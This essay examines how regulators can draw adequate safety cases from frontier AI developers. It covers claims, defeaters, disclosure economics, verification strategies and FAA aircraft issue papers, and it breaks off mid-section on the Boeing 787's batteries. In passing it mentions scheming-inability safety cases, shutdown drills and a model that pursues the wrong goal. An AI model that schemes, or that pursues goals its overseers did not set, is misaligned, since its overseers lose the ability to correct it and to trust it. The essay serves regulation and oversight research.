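# How regulators can obtain adequate safety cases from AI developers through repeated questioning

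## What is a safety case, and what makes one inadequate?

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The company that builds or runs the system writes it for whoever must decide whether the system may go into use, which may be a regulator, a military customer, or the company's own management. British nuclear operators have written safety cases since the 1960s, and since 2024 researchers and several AI companies have tried to write them for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models).

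Aircraft and drug regulators review applications that serve much the same purpose as safety cases, and they rarely accept the first version. They send questions and withhold approval until the answers are satisfactory. Before asking whether regulators could treat AI developers the same way, it helps to know what an adequate safety case contains and what makes one inadequate.

### The parts, and a small example

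A claim is a statement the developer wants the reader to accept. Evidence is the test results, records and other data offered to support it, and the argument is the reasoning that links evidence to claims, or claims to one another. The context specifies which version of the system the case covers, who will use it and where. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) adds the defeater, a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence.

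Here is a small case, cut down and adapted from a hypothetical one that they work through.

- **Context:** a general-purpose model that the public reaches through the developer's own servers.
- **Top claim:** deploying the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.
- **Supporting claim A:** the model gives attackers no real help with known kinds of cyberattack. *Evidence:* on a set of hacking tasks it scored no higher than an apprentice-level baseline.
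- **Supporting claim B:** if a new kind of AI-enabled attack appears, the developer will take the model offline within seven days. *Evidence:* a successful drill of the shutdown procedure.
- **Defeater:** nobody loses money in a drill, and managers facing a real shutdown might stall.

The drill result is still valid, but because of the defeater it no longer shows what would happen in a real emergency. Until the developer deals with the defeater, claim B and the top claim are both unsupported. Real safety cases are far bigger than this example. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) tabulates six published cases, which have about 370 claims, defeaters and pieces of evidence on average.

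### From nuclear plants to AI models

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965. Offshore oil, defence, car making, healthcare and high-rise housing followed. Safety cases suit regulation in which the state sets a goal and leaves companies to show how they meet it.

Safety cases reached frontier AI in 2024 through two papers, one by Joshua Clymer and others and the other, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024). The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, took up the subject the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote safety cases into their safety frameworks. Safety cases appealed to people partly because they were dissatisfied with those frameworks. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) collected complaints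 that the frameworks were too vague, too narrow and too hard to check from outside, and proposed that companies commit to producing safety cases at set milestones. By September 2026 OpenAI was arguing, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

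A safety case differs from a checklist, which works well where someone has already settled how much assurance work is enough. In car electronics, for example, the standard ISO 26262 specifies how much is required for each level of risk. Frontier AI has no established equivalent, so completing a checklist shows only that the developer did what the list's author thought of.

A safety case also differs from the reports that AI companies publish with new models, usually called system cards or model cards. These reports contain much of the evidence that a safety case would use, such as test scores, descriptions of safeguards, and accounts of outside testing. But they tend to lack the reasoning from the scores to a conclusion about safety. If a report gives a model's score on a hacking test as 40%, the reader still has to work out whether that score is reassuring.

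### Five ways a case can be inadequate

The simplest failure is an **undefined claim**. "Does not pose unacceptable risk" means little until the developer specifies the harm and how much of it would be unacceptable. Pistillo gives the example of "meaningfully improved assistance", a phrase that OpenAI's 2023 framework used about help with weapons of mass destruction and that reasonable people could interpret differently. A term's meaning can also change within a document. Barrett and colleagues warn developers to check that "uplift", the extra help a model gives an attacker, does not have a strict meaning in the top claim and a looser one further down.

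A **missing hazard**, meaning a potential source of harm that the case never addresses, is harder to spot because every sentence in the document may be true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives a cyber example that measures harm only in dollars, and acknowledges that this leaves out every other kind of harm. An attack that disabled a hospital might kill patients but do comparatively little financial damage.

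A safety case is also inadequate if its **evidence does not bear on the claim**. Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building and testing safety cases, offers several ways to measure this. One is P(C|E) − P(C), the probability of the claim given the evidence minus the probability the reader would have assigned without it. Suppose a reviewer was 90% sure that a model could not help attackers, and 91% sure after reading the test results. The difference is 0.01, so the test contributed almost nothing, even though the reviewer's final confidence is high. This can easily happen with AI models, because if the tasks are too hard, a dangerous model will fail them along with a harmless one.

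Even simple arithmetic can rest on an **unstated assumption**. In the fuller version of the cyber case, the seven days consist of one day to detect the new attack, five to revise the safety case and one to take the model offline. The total is seven only if each step starts as soon as the previous one ends. Barrett and colleagues state that condition as a separate claim, so a reviewer can challenge it.

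Finally, a case may have **no condition under which it lapses**. After a model's release, its developer can give it new tools, and attackers learn. If the case has no expiry date or trigger for withdrawal, people go on citing it after such changes. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines do contain a trigger. Bu Shuqing (2026) reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that if a new problem such as a security hole could invalidate the safety case, OpenAI must start a prepared plan to pause all affected training runs.

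None of these faults shows that the system is dangerous. Assurance 2.0 makes this distinction by marking a claim "unsupported" while a doubt about it remains open, and "false" only when a confirmed doubt contradicts it. A regulator who returns a case as inadequate is saying that the developer has not shown the model to be safe, though it may be. It is worse when a tidy document accompanies a dangerous system, a failure that Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", after the 2009 Nimrod Review into the loss of a British military aircraft.

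### Boilerplate and evasive answers

When a regulator writes back about a weakness, the developer's reply can fail in two different ways. The defeater above, for example, raises the question of how the developer knows that its managers would shut the model down if that meant losing revenue.

A boilerplate answer is so general that a developer with an unsafe system could give it just as truthfully: "We take safety extremely seriously and maintain robust procedures for responding to incidents." An evasive answer addresses a different or narrower question than the one asked: "Our shutdown procedure worked in all three of the drills we ran this spring."

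The boilerplate sentence is equally likely whether the managers would act or stall, so by the measure above it should not change the reader's view. The sentence about drills is informative, but it answers a different question, which is whether the procedure works. This makes it more dangerous than the boilerplate, because a reviewer with forty replies to read may see specific, checkable facts and move on without noticing that the original question is unanswered.

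The length and polish of a safety case no longer reveal much about its adequacy either. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that when developers are rushed and AI drafts the documents, a safety case may be coherent even though nobody has understood the system it covers. They propose testing whether the decision-maker can explain the case, reason from it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. They have designed such tests but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

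### Who has to prove what

The consequences of a bad answer depend on whether the company needs approval before it can sell its product. In the United States, a drug company may not market a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and a manufacturer needs the Federal Aviation Administration to certify a new airliner design. The applicant bears the burden of proof, so if it cannot persuade the agency, or stops replying, the product stays off the market without the agency having to prove that it is dangerous.

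If a company can sell a product without prior approval, the regulator must find and prove a danger or a breach of the rules, often with evidence that only the company holds. The product stays on sale in the meantime, so the company loses nothing by delaying and has good reason to give empty answers.

American AI developers are mostly in this second position. Congress has not passed a law requiring them to get approval before releasing a model. OpenAI says it wants mandatory national safety requirements and promises to support state bills "until Congress acts". Buhl and colleagues hold that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. This principle puts the burden on developers, but it cannot by itself stop them from releasing a model.

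OpenAI's guidelines create something closer to an approval regime inside the company. According to Bu's report, a member of another team writes a dissenting report on each safety case, the training team must respond, and any senior leader on the review panel can veto the run. This shifts the burden onto the people who want to train the model. But the senior leaders work for OpenAI, and OpenAI can change the rules.

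### Do AI safety cases meet the older standard?

The papers that brought safety cases to AI justified the idea by pointing to its record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the safety engineering tradition at the University of York, argue that this justification only works if AI safety cases use the same methods as those industries, and they think that on the whole AI safety cases do not.

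The York authors' main complaint is that most AI safety cases concern a finished model and the decision to release it. In the older industries, engineers start the safety case when design starts and maintain it until the system is scrapped. The York authors point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because test aircraft failed to crash. They also find the choice of hazards erratic. Clymer and his co-authors define a catastrophe by billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and the York authors ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only once the damage reaches that size.

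Another complaint is that some safety cases offer evidence for a claim without the argument that connects the two. This omission can hide a problematic assumption. In an influential 2024 template for cyber risk, for example, the claim that a model poses no risk of novel attacks rests directly on evidence. Barrett and colleagues had already written out a possible argument for that claim, and doing so exposed the assumption that no time passes between detection, revision and shutdown.

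AI developers have a partial defence. Nobody designs a model's abilities the way an engineer designs a turbine blade, so much of what anyone knows about a model has to come from testing it once it is built. Feakins and colleagues concede that many of the older industries' quantitative methods may not transfer to AI, and that some of the AI papers do briefly discuss development. OpenAI says its safety cases may not be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, partly because each new generation of models is unpredictably complex. But this defence does not explain why a safety case's purpose would be unclear. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had meant it as research.

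Practice has begun to change, at least on timing. The September guidelines apply during training, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers would do better to concentrate on gathering evidence. He has a point, because a team that sets out to show that its model is safe will tend to conclude that it is. Barrett and colleagues share the worry, but they would let the developer argue its side as hard as it likes and appoint challengers, some from outside the company, to try to break the argument, much as a court relies on both a defence and a prosecution. Greenblatt's objection seems right when a safety case has no such challengers.

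### Can confidence be a number?

A reader who has finished a safety case will want to know how sure to be of the top claim, and a percentage would be convenient. Barrett and colleagues tried to produce one for the seven-day claim. Its support consists of seven components: three links from evidence to a claim, and four side-claims such as the one about delays. If all seven must hold and they are independent of one another, the overall confidence is their product. To reach 95% overall, each component needs a probability *p* such that

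*p*⁷ = 0.95, which gives *p* ≈ 0.993.

The developer would have to be 99.3% sure of every component, including how its own managers would behave in a crisis, to be 95% sure of one small part of the case. With more modest illustrative figures (60%, 90% and 80% for the three evidence links, plus some doubt about the side-claims), overall confidence in that part fell to about 20%. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts instead of multiplying the confidences, gave zero.

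The results are low partly because of the method. Every extra claim that carries any doubt lowers the total, so a thorough case scores worse than a careless one that covers less. It is also doubtful that the three steps are independent, since the same team and budget may be responsible for all of them. Bloomfield and Rushby give little weight to the absolute figures and recommend using them for comparison, for instance to find which doubt most needs addressing.

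The inputs are no better supported. Barrett and colleagues had a panel of 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, estimate how likely various defeaters were to hold. The panel estimated a 67% probability for the defeater that developers have incentives not to shut a model down, with a spread of only six points over ten runs. The estimate is highly repeatable, but it gives a regulator no information about the managers of any particular company.

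In an earlier study, researchers interviewed 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical methods and one had a positive view. These methods also take a lot of work. Diemert and Weber estimate that scoring a case of about 350 parts would take 13 to 26 hours, depending on the method, but they assume an average of five minutes for each judgement about a piece of evidence. That is plenty of time to check that somebody signed a document but far too little to judge whether a hacking test drew out everything a model can do, so scoring an AI safety case would probably take much longer.

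*Certus* (2025), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, proposes that reviewers state their confidence in words such as "high" or "very low", which software then combines according to rules the reviewer sets. Words avoid false precision, but a rating of "high" can still be hard to justify. Whether confidence is stated in words or numbers, a regulator will learn more by asking which doubts remain open and what the developer did about each than by asking for an overall score.

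## Why would a second question reveal what the first did not?

When a regulator asks a developer which doubts remain, it relies on the party with the most to lose from an honest answer. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, usually with shopkeepers or company managers instead of developers. They first found that a single question is enough under certain conditions, because a careful listener will assume that anything the speaker leaves out is unfavorable. Follow-up questions become useful when those conditions fail, as they often do with AI developers.

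### Why silence can give a developer away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explained the argument with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may reveal as little as he likes but may not lie. If he labels the box "at least six apples", a buyer should conclude it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If he leaves the label off, the buyer should assume the box is empty. Sellers can foresee these conclusions, so they disclose the true number.

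Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) generalised the argument and mentioned a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator as one application. The listener in this model adopts "extreme skepticism", assuming that the speaker withholds only very unfavourable information. Economists call the result unravelling, because the silent speakers with the most favourable information disclose it first, followed by those with the next most favourable, and so on.

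Suppose four AI developers have each measured how often their model's safeguards fail on dangerous requests, and the failure rates are 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. The regulator knows these four figures but not which developer has which. Each developer wants the regulator to estimate its rate as low as possible.

| Step | Developers still silent | Average rate among them | Who does better by disclosing |
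|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% | 9% | 1% and 5% |
| 2 | 10%, 20% | 15% | 10% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | nobody |

At first the regulator assumes that a silent developer has the average rate, 9%, so the two best developers disclose theirs. Only the 10% and 20% developers are left, so the regulator now assumes a rate of 15% for a silent developer, and the 10% developer discloses too. The regulator then knows the last developer's rate even if that developer stays silent. These are steps in everyone's reasoning and take no time, so in theory the regulator needs to ask only once.

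A vague answer reveals the developer's failure rate in the same way. If the developer reports only that its rate is "below 15%", the regulator should assume 10%, which is the worst of the four possible rates consistent with that statement.

This depends on the regulator knowing what to ask. Grossman acknowledged in a footnote that a buyer who wants a few specific facts can ask for them, but a house has so many possible defects that the buyer "literally has no idea of what to ask". A law could instead oblige sellers to disclose everything important, but Grossman warned that sellers who fear lawsuits would then disclose so much that the disclosures would be too noisy to reveal quality.

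A regulator's first request about a new AI model has to be broad, and the reply may be a safety case with hundreds of parts. The regulator can use that reply to decide which specific questions to ask next. A developer's failure to answer a specific question is much more informative than an omission from a long document.

### A developer that may have nothing to disclose

The four developers in the example had all run the test, and the regulator knew they had. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offered two theories of why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt the company's future earnings. Later economists took up one of them, that managers can withhold information because outsiders cannot tell whether they have it.

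To see what this does to the example, take 80 developers, of whom 40 never ran the test. The other 40 did, and ten of them got each of the four results. The untested developers have nothing to disclose, and their models would average 9% if anyone measured them. The developers with rates of 1%, 5% and 10% all do better by disclosing. That leaves the 40 untested developers and the ten with a rate of 20%, so the regulator should read silence as

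(40 × 9% + 10 × 20%) / 50 = 11.2%.

The 20% developers can now stay quiet and look almost nine points safer than they are, because the regulator can't tell them apart from the untested developers. The untested developers look two points less safe as a result.

How much a developer can hide by staying silent depends on how plausible it is that it never ran the test. If only eight of the 80 had skipped it, a regulator would infer 16.6% from silence. A regulator that knows a test is routine in the industry can therefore draw a stronger conclusion from a missing result.

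A follow-up question can stop developers that withheld a test result from passing as untested. Suppose the regulator asks each silent developer whether it ran the test, and demands the computing logs and internal messages that would show whether it did. The 40 untested developers can answer "no" and let the regulator check the records. Each of the other ten has to produce its result, lie, or refuse to answer, and refusing implies a rate of 20%, because an untested developer has no reason to refuse. The first question could not separate the two groups because both gave the same reply.

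Asking whether the test took place can backfire, however, if the regulator is lenient towards developers that answer "no". Suppose it approves any model with an estimated failure rate below 10%. A developer that truthfully says it ran no test is assigned the average estimate, 9%, and passes. If it had run the test, it would have had an even chance of finding a rate of 10% or 20% and failing, so it does better by not testing. To prevent this, the regulator can require the test, so that every developer has a result and silence again suggests a bad one, or it can treat an untested claim as unsupported.

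Developers can also report their good results and leave out the bad ones. Milgrom's proof assumes that the listener can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom also studied a listener who has time for only some of the data, and found that the speaker shows the most favourable items. This does not fool the listener, who assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item he saw. But he can assume this only if he knows that something was left out, so a regulator has to ask how many tests the developer ran.

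### How much is an answer worth?

A regulator can judge an answer by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a developer with an adequate safety case would give that answer divided by the probability that a developer with an inadequate one would. Milgrom used this ratio to define good and bad news, and called a signal neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth.

Suppose 70 of 100 safety cases are adequate and 30 are not, so the regulator starts with a 30% probability that any given case is inadequate. If developers would give the same boilerplate answer in 90% of the cases in each group, the regulator would hear it in 63 adequate cases and 27 inadequate ones, and the probability that a case with that answer is inadequate would still be 30%.

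Now suppose that 90% of developers with adequate cases would give the answer, but only 20% of those with inadequate ones. The regulator receives it from 63 developers with adequate cases and 6 with inadequate ones, so the probability that the case is inadequate falls to 6/69, or about 9%. The likelihood ratio is 90/20, or 4.5. With this question, a missing answer is also informative. Of the 31 developers that fail to give the answer, 24 have inadequate cases, so the probability rises to 77%.

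The likelihood ratio of a developer's answer does not depend on the reader's prior beliefs, whereas the change in the reader's confidence, P(C|E) − P(C), does. Two officials who disagree about how trustworthy the developer is can still agree on the ratio, and they can estimate it before they send the question. If they cannot think why a developer with an inadequate case would struggle to reply, the question is not worth sending.

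If a second question has the same ratio and tests something independent of the first, two good answers reduce the probability of an inadequate case to about 2%. Asking the first question again in different words achieves nothing, since a developer that could answer it once can answer it again.

A second question can also show that the first answer was weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose the developer answered "our model passed the test", and an inadequate model passes 20% of the time by luck. If the developer can run the test ten times and report only a pass, an inadequate model will pass at least once 89% of the time, assuming the runs are independent. Nearly every adequate model will also pass at least once, so the reported pass lowers the probability of an inadequate case only from 30% to about 28%. The regulator cannot tell a first-time pass from the best of ten attempts until it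 asks how many times the developer ran the test.

A developer that designs its own test can influence a regulator's decision even if it reports every result honestly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants to be right. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the law requires the prosecutor to report everything the investigation finds. The prosecutor can arrange an investigation that points to all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows how the investigation works and is still just willing to convict all 60, since half of them are guilty. More questions about the method would not help, because the judge already understands it. The judge needs the power to order a different investigation. A regulator is in the same position if a developer reports true scores on a test that dangerous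 models often pass.

### Which claims should a regulator check?

No regulator can verify every part of a large safety case. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) worked out what a listener should do if she can check only one of the speaker's claims. The speaker always wants her to accept, but she wants to accept only when the facts justify it, and wrongly accepting is as bad for her as wrongly refusing.

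In their first example, a case has two features, each with a score from 0 to 1, and all values are equally likely. The case is adequate if the scores add up to at least 1. For an AI developer, the features might be the strength of its safeguards and the strength of its monitoring. If the regulator ignores what the developer says and always checks the safeguards, its best rule is to accept scores of at least 1/2, and it will be wrong a quarter of the time. Suppose it instead lets the developer name its stronger feature and checks that one. The pass mark then has to rise, to 2/3, because the developer chooses what the regulator sees. With this rule the regulator is wrong a sixth of the time, and no other rule with a single check does better.

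Random checks are better in some other situations. Suppose there are three claims, each true or false with equal probability, and the case is adequate if at least two are true. The regulator asks the developer to name two true claims and checks one of them at random. A developer with only one true claim has to name a false one as well, and the regulator catches it half the time. The regulator's error rate is 3/16, compared with 1/4 for the best rule without randomness.

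Checking single claims may also be useless. In one of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, a speaker says that two facts agree. If there are more than two possible values and all combinations are equally likely, a listener who can check only one fact does no better than by refusing everyone. A regulator that wants to know whether a developer's internal risk assessment matches its public one has to read both.

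The paper's central proof shows why one check is not enough to prevent errors. Suppose three developers each say that claims A and B are true, and a safety case is adequate only if both are. Both claims are true for the first developer, only A for the second, and only B for the third. If the regulator checks one claim and accepts every developer that passes, it wrongly accepts the developer for which only that claim is true. If it refuses all three, it wrongly rejects the first. Whatever it does with one check, its probabilities of error on the three developers add up to at least one. With a second check, it can examine both claims and make no errors.

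The advice to check the strongest claim suits arguments in which a strong claim can make up for a weak one. In many safety arguments, however, every claim has to be true. If one claim in seven is false, checking one at random misses it six times out of seven, and checking three different claims at random still misses it four times out of seven. Checking the same claim every time is worse, because the developer can predict the check and make sure that claim is sound.

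*Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020) tested the two-feature problem on 192 students at the University of Nottingham. In each of 30 rounds, a computer dealt one player, the sender, two cards numbered from 1 to 9. A hand was good if its cards added up to at least 11. The sender told another player, the receiver, what the cards were, and could lie. The receiver saw one of the cards and then accepted or rejected the hand. Senders earned 50 pence for each acceptance, and receivers earned 50 pence for each correct decision. The receiver chose which card to see in half the sessions, and the sender chose which card to show in the other half.

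Senders reported fewer than 20% of their bad hands truthfully. Senders whose bad hand included one high card (7 or more) usually told the truth about that card and exaggerated the low one enough to make the hand look good. They did this 79% of the time when they controlled which card the receiver saw, and 61% of the time when the receiver chose. Such a report resembles an evasive answer because the part the listener is likely to check is accurate.

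Receivers who chose which card to check made the right decision 78% of the time. Burdea and colleagues calculated that these receivers could have reached 85% by always checking the card with the higher claimed value, and accepting only if the sender had described the hand as good, the claim was true, and the card was at least 7. They would have reached 79% by checking a card at random and accepting whenever the sender had described the hand as good and the claim about that card was true.

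Receivers were right 77% of the time when the sender chose the card, which is not significantly different from 78%. In a 2006 companion paper, Glazer and Rubinstein showed that a listener using the best rule does equally well either way. So a regulator may lose little by letting a developer choose its best evidence, if the regulator sets a high enough standard for that evidence and one strong feature can make up for a weak one.

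### Do people read silence sceptically enough?

Unravelling requires a listener who assumes the worst about whatever is withheld. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which a sender could disclose private information or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. On average, senders correctly predicted how receivers would act, and the senders who withheld more were those who expected withholding to benefit them.

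In the example with four developers, a regulator that makes this mistake never gets past the first step. It assumes that silence means 9%, so the 10% and 20% developers both stay quiet, although their true average is 15%. Feedback is unlikely to correct an AI regulator quickly. The players in the experiment could learn over many rounds, but an official who is too trusting about a rare catastrophic failure may see no sign of the mistake for years.

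A column about the experiment on the economics site VoxEU concluded that policymakers should help customers understand silence. A regulator can also avoid having to interpret silence by asking about whatever is missing. The developer must then supply the information, refuse openly, or make a false statement, and people seem to react much more strongly to false statements than to omissions. In the Nottingham experiment, receivers who chose which card to see rejected 95% of the hands in which they caught the sender misreporting it. The comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments used different games, but it favours asking over inferring.

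The listener also has to pay attention to the answer. Milgrom noted that his model has another outcome, in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman therefore makes only uninformative ones. He set it aside as unnatural because nobody would ignore precise information that bears on the decision. That outcome is easier to imagine at an agency with few technical staff and thousands of pages to read. If developers believe that nobody reads their replies, they have no reason to write informative ones.

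### When the theory fails

Grossman and Milgrom both assume that the speaker cannot lie. This is reasonable for apples, which the buyer can count, but the regulator cannot similarly check a statement such as "our managers would shut the model down even at great cost". Partial verification may not be enough either. Silva (2024), in *Information transmission in persuasion models with imperfect verification*, studied a decision-maker whose only check is a signal correlated with what the speaker knows. For some patterns of correlation, she gains nothing from hearing the speaker that she could not get from her own signal.

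Grossman suggested that a warranty can substitute for verification in such cases. A buyer cannot inspect the quality of a car's construction but can see whether the car breaks down, so a seller who offers less than full cover reveals that he expects breakdowns. A regulator could similarly ask a developer what it will forfeit if a stated event occurs, such as a shutdown that takes longer than seven days. This works for losses the developer can afford to cover, but a promise to pay for a disaster that would bankrupt the company reveals little.

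Penalties matter even when the regulator can verify answers. A developer profits from lying if the gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose a reassuring answer lets a developer release a model early and earn an extra $200 million, and the regulator detects one false answer in ten. The penalty would have to exceed $2 billion to make lying unprofitable. The developer must also lose something by staying silent. Grossman's silent seller gets a lower price for his apples, but a developer that can release its model without approval loses nothing if its silence leads an official to privately raise an estimate of the model's failure rate from 9% to 20%.

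Disclosure may also be costly for honest developers. Grossman stated that his theorem does not hold in that case, and urged "extreme caution" about drawing policy conclusions from it. Suppose that publishing a test result exposes trade secrets, and that a developer would accept a failure-rate estimate six percentage points higher to avoid this. The 10% developer then stays silent along with the 20% one, because disclosing would lower its estimate by only five points, from 15% to 10%. Its silence is therefore no longer a sign that it has the worst model. If the regulator can receive the result in confidence, disclosure is less costly and silence becomes more informative again.

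Better checking does not always lead to better evidence. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) models a speaker who chooses what evidence to give a public audience whose members can pay to verify it. As verification gets cheaper, the speaker does best by providing less informative evidence, because people are more likely to check claims that would change their beliefs a lot. The usual result for a single listener is the opposite, so this problem is more of a concern for AI companies' published reports than for their replies to a regulator. It is still a reason for the regulator to specify the evidence it wants.

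Finally, developers learn from a regulator's questions what it is worried about and often what it would like to hear. Suppose again that 90% of developers with adequate cases would give a certain answer, and 20% of those with inadequate cases would. If the second group learns to give that answer 90% of the time too, the probability that a case is inadequate rises from 9% back to 30%. Developers can also learn from questions put to others, as companies can from the comment letters that the US Securities and Exchange Commission publishes. Answers that depend on records from before the developer saw the question are harder to rehearse. A developer can quickly write a new shutdown policy once it knows the regulator wants one, but it cannot honestly produce minutes of a shutdown drill it never held.

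## How do issue papers settle disputes in aircraft certification?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a new airliner's design by issuing a type certificate, without which the manufacturer cannot sell the aircraft. During its review, FAA engineers write an issue paper on each significant question, which records the FAA's position, the manufacturer's position, and the conclusion.

The FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (Order 8110.112A, 2014) sets out the procedure. Before issue papers existed, the FAA and applicants dealt with certification problems in conversation and by letter, without formal coordination. Many problems stayed unresolved, and nobody recognised this until late in the project, when design changes are difficult and expensive. FAA staff must therefore prioritise identifying significant issues over resolving them. The FAA lists the 2014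 order as active, and a 2023 order has added rules on escalation and appeals.

### What calls for an issue paper

Routine questions do not need an issue paper. If an applicant proposes a method of compliance that FAA guidance already accepts, the project manager enters it in a checklist. But a matter that is routine for an experienced manufacturer may need a paper if the applicant has never certified an aircraft.

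These are the main reasons for writing one:

| Reason | What the paper has to settle |
|---|---|
| Certification basis | Which regulations, in which versions, the design must meet |
| Method of compliance | Which test or analysis will show that an unusual design meets a rule |
| Equivalent level of safety | Whether other features make up for not meeting a rule to the letter |
| Special conditions | What extra rules a novel feature needs |
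| New technology | How to show that a new technology meets existing rules, where the answer will set a precedent |
| Unsafe feature | What the applicant must correct before the FAA can certify the design |

Issue papers about methods of compliance are the most common. The FAA also writes them when it changes its interpretation of a rule or learns of a hazard that regulators did not know about when they wrote the rule.

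Equivalent level of safety findings and special conditions are easy to confuse. An equivalent level of safety finding applies when an adequate rule exists but the design does not literally satisfy it. The applicant has to request the finding and supply the data. Special conditions apply when a design has a novel feature that the existing rules do not adequately cover. The FAA writes new rules for that design alone and publishes them for comment in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. It may not use special conditions to impose tougher rules on a design with no novel feature.

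### From question to conclusion

An issue paper has four stages. At stage 1, the FAA states the issue and gives the background, in factual language that everyone involved can understand. Stage 2 adds the FAA's position, including what the applicant must do. Stage 3 adds the applicant's position, usually word for word, or a note that the applicant chose not to give one. Stage 4 is the conclusion, which sets out the final requirements.

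Most issue papers start at stage 2, with the FAA's position already written. The applicant goes first when it wants something the FAA could not yet have a view on, such as an equivalent-safety finding or a method of compliance outside existing policy.

The order includes a sample paper about titanium engine mounts. The regulations require engine mounts to be fireproof, which they define as "equivalent to steel", but titanium may not carry loads as well as steel at high temperatures. To resolve this doubt, the FAA requires the applicant to expose the mounts to a flame of 2,000°F (about 1,100°C) for 15 minutes while they carry a load. Unless the applicant has a better estimate of the loads, the mounts must withstand the full limit loads of flight for the first five minutes. After that, the applicant may assume that the crew has shut the engine down and apply the loads specified for a damaged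 aircraft. The applicant may use validated analysis for part of this demonstration.

The engineers who work with the applicant cannot issue a paper by themselves. Their own office must agree, and specialists and managers initial a grid showing who has reviewed the text. Then the "accountable directorate", the office responsible for the standards for that type of aircraft, must sign each stage before it goes to the applicant. One of its main tasks is to compare the paper with similar papers from other projects, which makes it harder for an applicant to get an easier answer from a friendlier office. (The FAA has since replaced its directorates with divisions.)

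By agreeing to a draft, the applicant confirms only that it understands the text and that the paper accurately reports the current status of the issue. It does not sign the conclusion. The FAA can therefore get an accurate record of a dispute without first persuading the applicant to accept its position.

### When the two sides disagree

If the applicant rejects the FAA's position, the project manager discusses it with the applicant, updates the paper with any new positions and sends it through FAA review again. This can happen several times. If the FAA only clarifies its position, it adds a dated statement and keeps the original. If either side changes its position significantly, the new version replaces the old one in the paper, with a note on where to find the old one. This keeps the paper readable, but readers have to look in other files to see how an applicant's argument changed under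 questioning.

The FAA can write its conclusion over the applicant's objection, as long as the applicant has had a chance to comment on the whole FAA position. A team of FAA managers, called the Type Certification Board, oversees each significant project. If its members cannot agree, the manager of the certification office or the directorate's management hears all the views and decides. The board's chair can call a formal meeting for this, and the applicant may request one.

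Once the directorate has approved a conclusion, the 2014 order requires any further appeal to focus on new information or a new proposal, so an applicant cannot win by repeating an argument the agency has already rejected. The FAA's reply must cite the issue paper's current stage and date, and state whether the new material justifies a revision or the conclusion stands.

The FAA must close every issue paper before it grants the certificate. If the applicant does not meet a paper's criteria, the project stays open and the FAA withholds its approval.

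Closing an issue paper means that the FAA has settled what the applicant must do, not that the aircraft has passed. The FAA checks compliance separately, and each paper names a milestone by which the applicant must submit its evidence and have it approved. The sample paper on engine mounts, for example, could be closed before anyone had run a fire test.

After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, Congress passed a law in 2020 that told the FAA to set up a stronger process for resolving disputes. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Issue Resolution and Appeal Processes* (2023) requires project managers to report missed milestones to the manager of the certification office. That manager must then agree on a new timeframe with the applicant or take the dispute to more senior people. This protects applicants from open-ended delay, but it could also pressure an engineer to accept a doubtful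 answer.

Both applicants and FAA employees can use the appeal process. An engineer who was directly involved and thinks the agency accepted a weak method of compliance can appeal within ten business days on the ground that the decision was wrong or inconsistent with the rules, even without new information. Three technical experts who had no direct part in the decision then review it. They must record whether anyone explicitly considered cost or delivery schedules, and compare the safety of the decision with that of the alternatives. If everyone meets the deadlines, their proposed decision reaches the FAA's head of aviation safety within 36 business days. The order forbids retaliation against people who appeal.

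### The Boeing 787's batteries

Boeing applied for a type certificate for the 787 in March 2003. In September 2004 it told the FAA that it intended to use lithium-ion batteries for both the main battery and the one that starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity when the main engines are off. The FAA's battery rules dated from 1965, with additions from the late 1970s on fires in nickel-cadmium batteries.

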